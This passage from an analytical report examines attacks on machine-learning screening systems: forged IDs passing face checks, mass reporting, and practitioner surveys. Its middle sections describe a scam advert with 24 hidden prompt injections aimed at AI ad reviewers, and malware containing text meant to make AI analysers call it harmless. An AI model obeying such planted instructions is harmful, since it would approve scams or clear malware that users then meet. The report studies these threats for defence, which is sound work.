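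The investigation began when one victim received a tax demand for 2024 betting winnings he had never had. At least one account had therefore produced taxable winnings.

The face-matching model may have been right to report a match, because the documents were genuine and the people in the videos were the people named on them. The sites' mistake was to assume that whoever sent the video was the person in it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe similar laboratory attacks. In one, the picture changes when the system shrinks it for the model, which then correctly labels the altered picture.

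Some victims of identity fraud first learn of it when they are investigated as suspects. Europa Press' *Exculpada una melillense investigada por estafas en tres juzgados* (2026) reports that police cleared a woman from Melilla, whom three courts had been investigating for fraud, after discovering that someone had used AI to forge her identity card. Until then, any business that had accepted the card would probably have recorded her as a dishonest customer. A classifier trained on those records would have learned nothing about forged cards, because the fraud was attributed to the customer.

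These cases were discovered through suspicious requests, a tax demand and a criminal investigation, so a count of such cases would miss any forged identity that led to none of these.

### A scam advert with 24 hidden instructions

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that sold "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 prompt injection attempts, mostly hidden from human visitors, aimed at getting AI ad reviewers to approve the page.

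The team states in its article that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed advert reviewer. Even so, people often describe this attack as the first to get an advert past an AI reviewer, perhaps because a heading in the article calls it a "bypass".

The page shows what its author wanted, but not whether an AI reviewer ever read it or what the reviewer decided. Even an approval would not prove that the injections worked, because the reviewer might have approved the same advert without the hidden text. The large language models in the Chinese moderation test, for example, missed 38% of harmful posts before anyone rewrote them. A platform could check whether the injections changed the decision by running its reviewer on the page with and without them.

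The author had labelled the injections in the code by method, which suggests they were working through a list in the hope that one would succeed. If each of the 24 injections had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be a 21% chance that at least one worked. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that ignores invisible text would ignore most of them.

Unit 42 rates the severity of injections by the attacker's intent, because it has little information about which ones work. A page that tells an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no AI with access to a database ever visits it. The team classed 9.5% of the injections it detected as attempts to get past moderation, but did not say how many it detected in total. About 85% of the injections relied on simple persuasion, such as claiming special authority.

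### Getting other people's posts removed

Some attackers want a moderation system to remove innocent posts. Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated abuse of its complaint tools to get accounts or posts wrongly taken down, usually to silence someone.

*Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other government critics. Its members submitted hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets. Some also created accounts in a target's name, then reported the real account as fake. Earlier that year Facebook had removed a separate Vietnamese group that organised its members to report posts they disliked, according to Pearson's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*.

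The network relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates of them. Many of the complaints came from real people using their own accounts, so Facebook's checks for scripts and hijacked accounts would have found little.

Gleicher doesn't report how many posts or accounts Facebook wrongly removed as a result. The evidence for the campaign comes only from Meta. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*, the Vietnamese government responded that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements. The article calls this claim false.

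Besides the Vietnam case, JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes a network, linked to Bolivia's government and ruling party, that combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures.

False reports could get an innocent user suspended even if the platform reviews each reported post on its merits. Suppose its reviewers wrongly remove 1% of the innocent posts they see. If attackers report 200 of an activist's innocent posts, the platform will remove two on average, and two violations might be enough to suspend the account. The platform could prevent this by ignoring sudden waves of complaints, but it might then ignore honest complaints too, because many people may report a very bad post within an hour. If the platform trains its classifier on complaints, false reports can also poison the classifier.

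Mass-produced accounts can be used for many kinds of abuse. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta believes someone was probably storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy. Their makers had evidently got past Facebook's registration checks on a large scale. The accounts' purpose is less certain, because most had not yet done anything.

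### Malware that targets or uses language models

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malicious Windows program that contained a prompt injection, text intended to make AI tools examining the file report that it was harmless. Check Point tested the injection on two OpenAI models, and it failed on both. The program appeared to be an unfinished prototype.

Google's threat researchers described a different approach that November. They had found malware designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. The feature for replacing the old code with the new version was switched off, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

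In the same report, Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used in a real operation in Ukraine. The malware used a language model to write commands for stealing documents and information about the infected computer. Google did not show that the model helped the malware evade a detector.

Malware that calls an outside model has a weakness, because the model's provider can block its access. But language models have become much better at programming since these reports, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence about what such malware could do at the end of 2026.

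Over about a month, Meta also analysed prompts to its own AI models that its classifier had flagged as possible requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and 1% involved evasion, such as getting past antivirus software or disguising malicious code. A prompt could count in more than one category.

Meta suggests that few of these users had reached the stage of deploying an attack, but evasion requests may also be harder to recognise. Someone who asks for help with an exploit often has to mention the exploit, while someone disguising a program can ask the model to reorganise some code without explaining why. If, to use invented figures, the classifier flagged 90% of exploit requests but only 5% of evasion requests, the true ratio of evasion to exploit requests would be 18 times the ratio among flagged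 prompts. Meta acknowledges that its findings depend on where and how it looks.

Meta also takes the pattern as a sign that AI is letting less skilled people develop attacks. One month of prompts can't show this without information about what the users could do before they had AI. Some of them may have been students or security researchers.

### What practitioners said before 2023

Several studies from 2020 to 2022 found that people who worked with machine learning gave little thought to attacks on it. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise them:

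- Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020. Most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks, and their main worry was poisoning.
- Boenisch and colleagues reported in 2021 that many developers had never thought about securing their models.
- Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers in 2022. Most lacked the understanding to secure a model in production, and a third felt insecure about attacks.
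- Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners in 2022 about defences against attacks on machine learning. The general response was to ask why they should bother.

These answers could mean that attacks were rare, or that nobody was looking for them. The first survey gives some reason to suspect that nobody was looking, since a company that doesn't know how to respond to an attack may not recognise one either. An analyst who finds a phishing page that the detector missed often can't tell whether the page's author caused the mistake on purpose, and a survey can only record the causes that respondents noticed.

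The survey respondents worked with machine learning in general, and many of them probably built models that nobody would make money by fooling, unlike staff who screen payments or adverts. The surveys also predate the widespread use of large language models, so they are a poor guide to what such staff think in 2026.

In 2021 Sun and colleagues studied mobile apps that used machine learning and found that 41% did not protect their models at all. This neglect can make attacks easier, because anyone who extracts a model from an app can plan a white-box attack on it.

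In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. But by the end of 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues could find only a few recorded security failures of machine-learning systems.

Surveys of victims, like surveys of staff, depend on respondents recognizing AI. Biometric Update cites one in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 had noticed a deepfake or other use of AI. If only half of the victims who encountered AI noticed it, the true share would be 24%, and if a quarter did, it would be 48%. Some victims may also have mistaken an ordinary fake for AI, which would make the 12% too high. Interpol gives a much higher figure for Africa, where AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in 2025. But that may include crimes in which the criminal only used a chatbot to write an email,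 which is very different from fooling a screening system.

### What researchers were studying

Researchers were publishing a great deal about attacks while these practitioners paid little attention to them. The audit of 88 conference papers by Apruzzese and colleagues shows what the researchers were working on from 2019 to 2021:

| Feature of the paper | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Focuses on attacks, not defences | 72% |
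| Considers evasion | 52% |
| Tests only neural networks | 89% |
| Experiments on images | 63% |
| Experiments on malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experiments on a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Never mentions economics | 27% |

About 55 papers used images, and only about four dealt with malware, phishing or intrusions. A practitioner at an antivirus company could reasonably have concluded that most of this research did not apply to their work. The image papers are more relevant to companies that check faces or moderate photographs, though a method for changing pixels invisibly is of little use to someone holding a forged card up to a webcam.

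The audit covers only three years and four conferences. Much of the research on fraud, malware and moderation described earlier appeared later or elsewhere.

Apruzzese and colleagues also found that researchers used the same terms for different attackers. In one paper, a "black-box" attacker knew nothing about the model and had no similar data. In another, the attacker had ready-made models trained for the same task. The simulated bank robber who trained a substitute detector on the bank's older payments would be a black-box attacker by the second definition but not the first. Two papers can therefore both report success against a black box even though one attacker had a much easier task. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the term and listing what the attacker knows about each part of the system.

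### The dispute over priorities

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, then chief scientist of the AI team at Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not the company's first concern. Saxe contrasted the single model that researchers usually attack with the long chain of checks in a real malware detector. Konstantin Berlin, the team's head, added that many attacks that were more common already got past detectors, and asked why Sophos should work on adversarial examples first.

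Battista Biggio, whose group had helped introduce gradient attacks in 2013, largely agreed that the usual measures of how small a change is were not useful for malware. But Biggio argued that an automated search through realistic changes to a file could reveal blind spots even in a complicated system. Biggio said the researchers had never expected to defeat a whole antivirus product, but wanted to show that some models, such as those that read a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than people thought.

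Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides were right about different attackers. Berlin meant attackers who send out disguised malware on a large scale, which gives Sophos many samples to study. Academic papers often imagine an attacker who acts rarely and tries to avoid notice, so a vendor would see the attack once or never and could learn little from it.

For a company with a limited budget, Apruzzese and colleagues recommend comparing the cost of a defence with the likelihood of the attack and the damage it would do. The annual benefit of a defence is roughly:

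*expected attacks per year × loss per attack × share of attacks the defence stops*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can afford only one of two defences, which cost the same. The first stops 40% of a common fraud that happens 1,000 times a year and costs $500 each time, so it saves $200,000 a year. The second stops half of all attacks by someone who has carefully studied the company's model. Such an attack would cost $1 million, but the company puts the chance of one at 2% a year, so the second defence saves an average of only $10,000 a year. The company should choose the first, as Berlin would.

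However, the choice depends on the 2% estimate, because the second defence would save more if the true chance were above 40%. The company probably based its estimate on how many such attacks it had seen, but a careful attacker would try to hide that the model had been the target. Biggio's kind of testing can improve the other estimates, though it can't supply this probability. If a search finds an easy disguise that works against the whole system, the company knows that an attack would need less skill than it had assumed.

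Researchers can rarely run that search on a real product because companies keep their system designs secret. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies publish simplified diagrams of their systems or set clear rules for outside testers. They also call for better forensic methods, which might show how real attackers choose their disguises.
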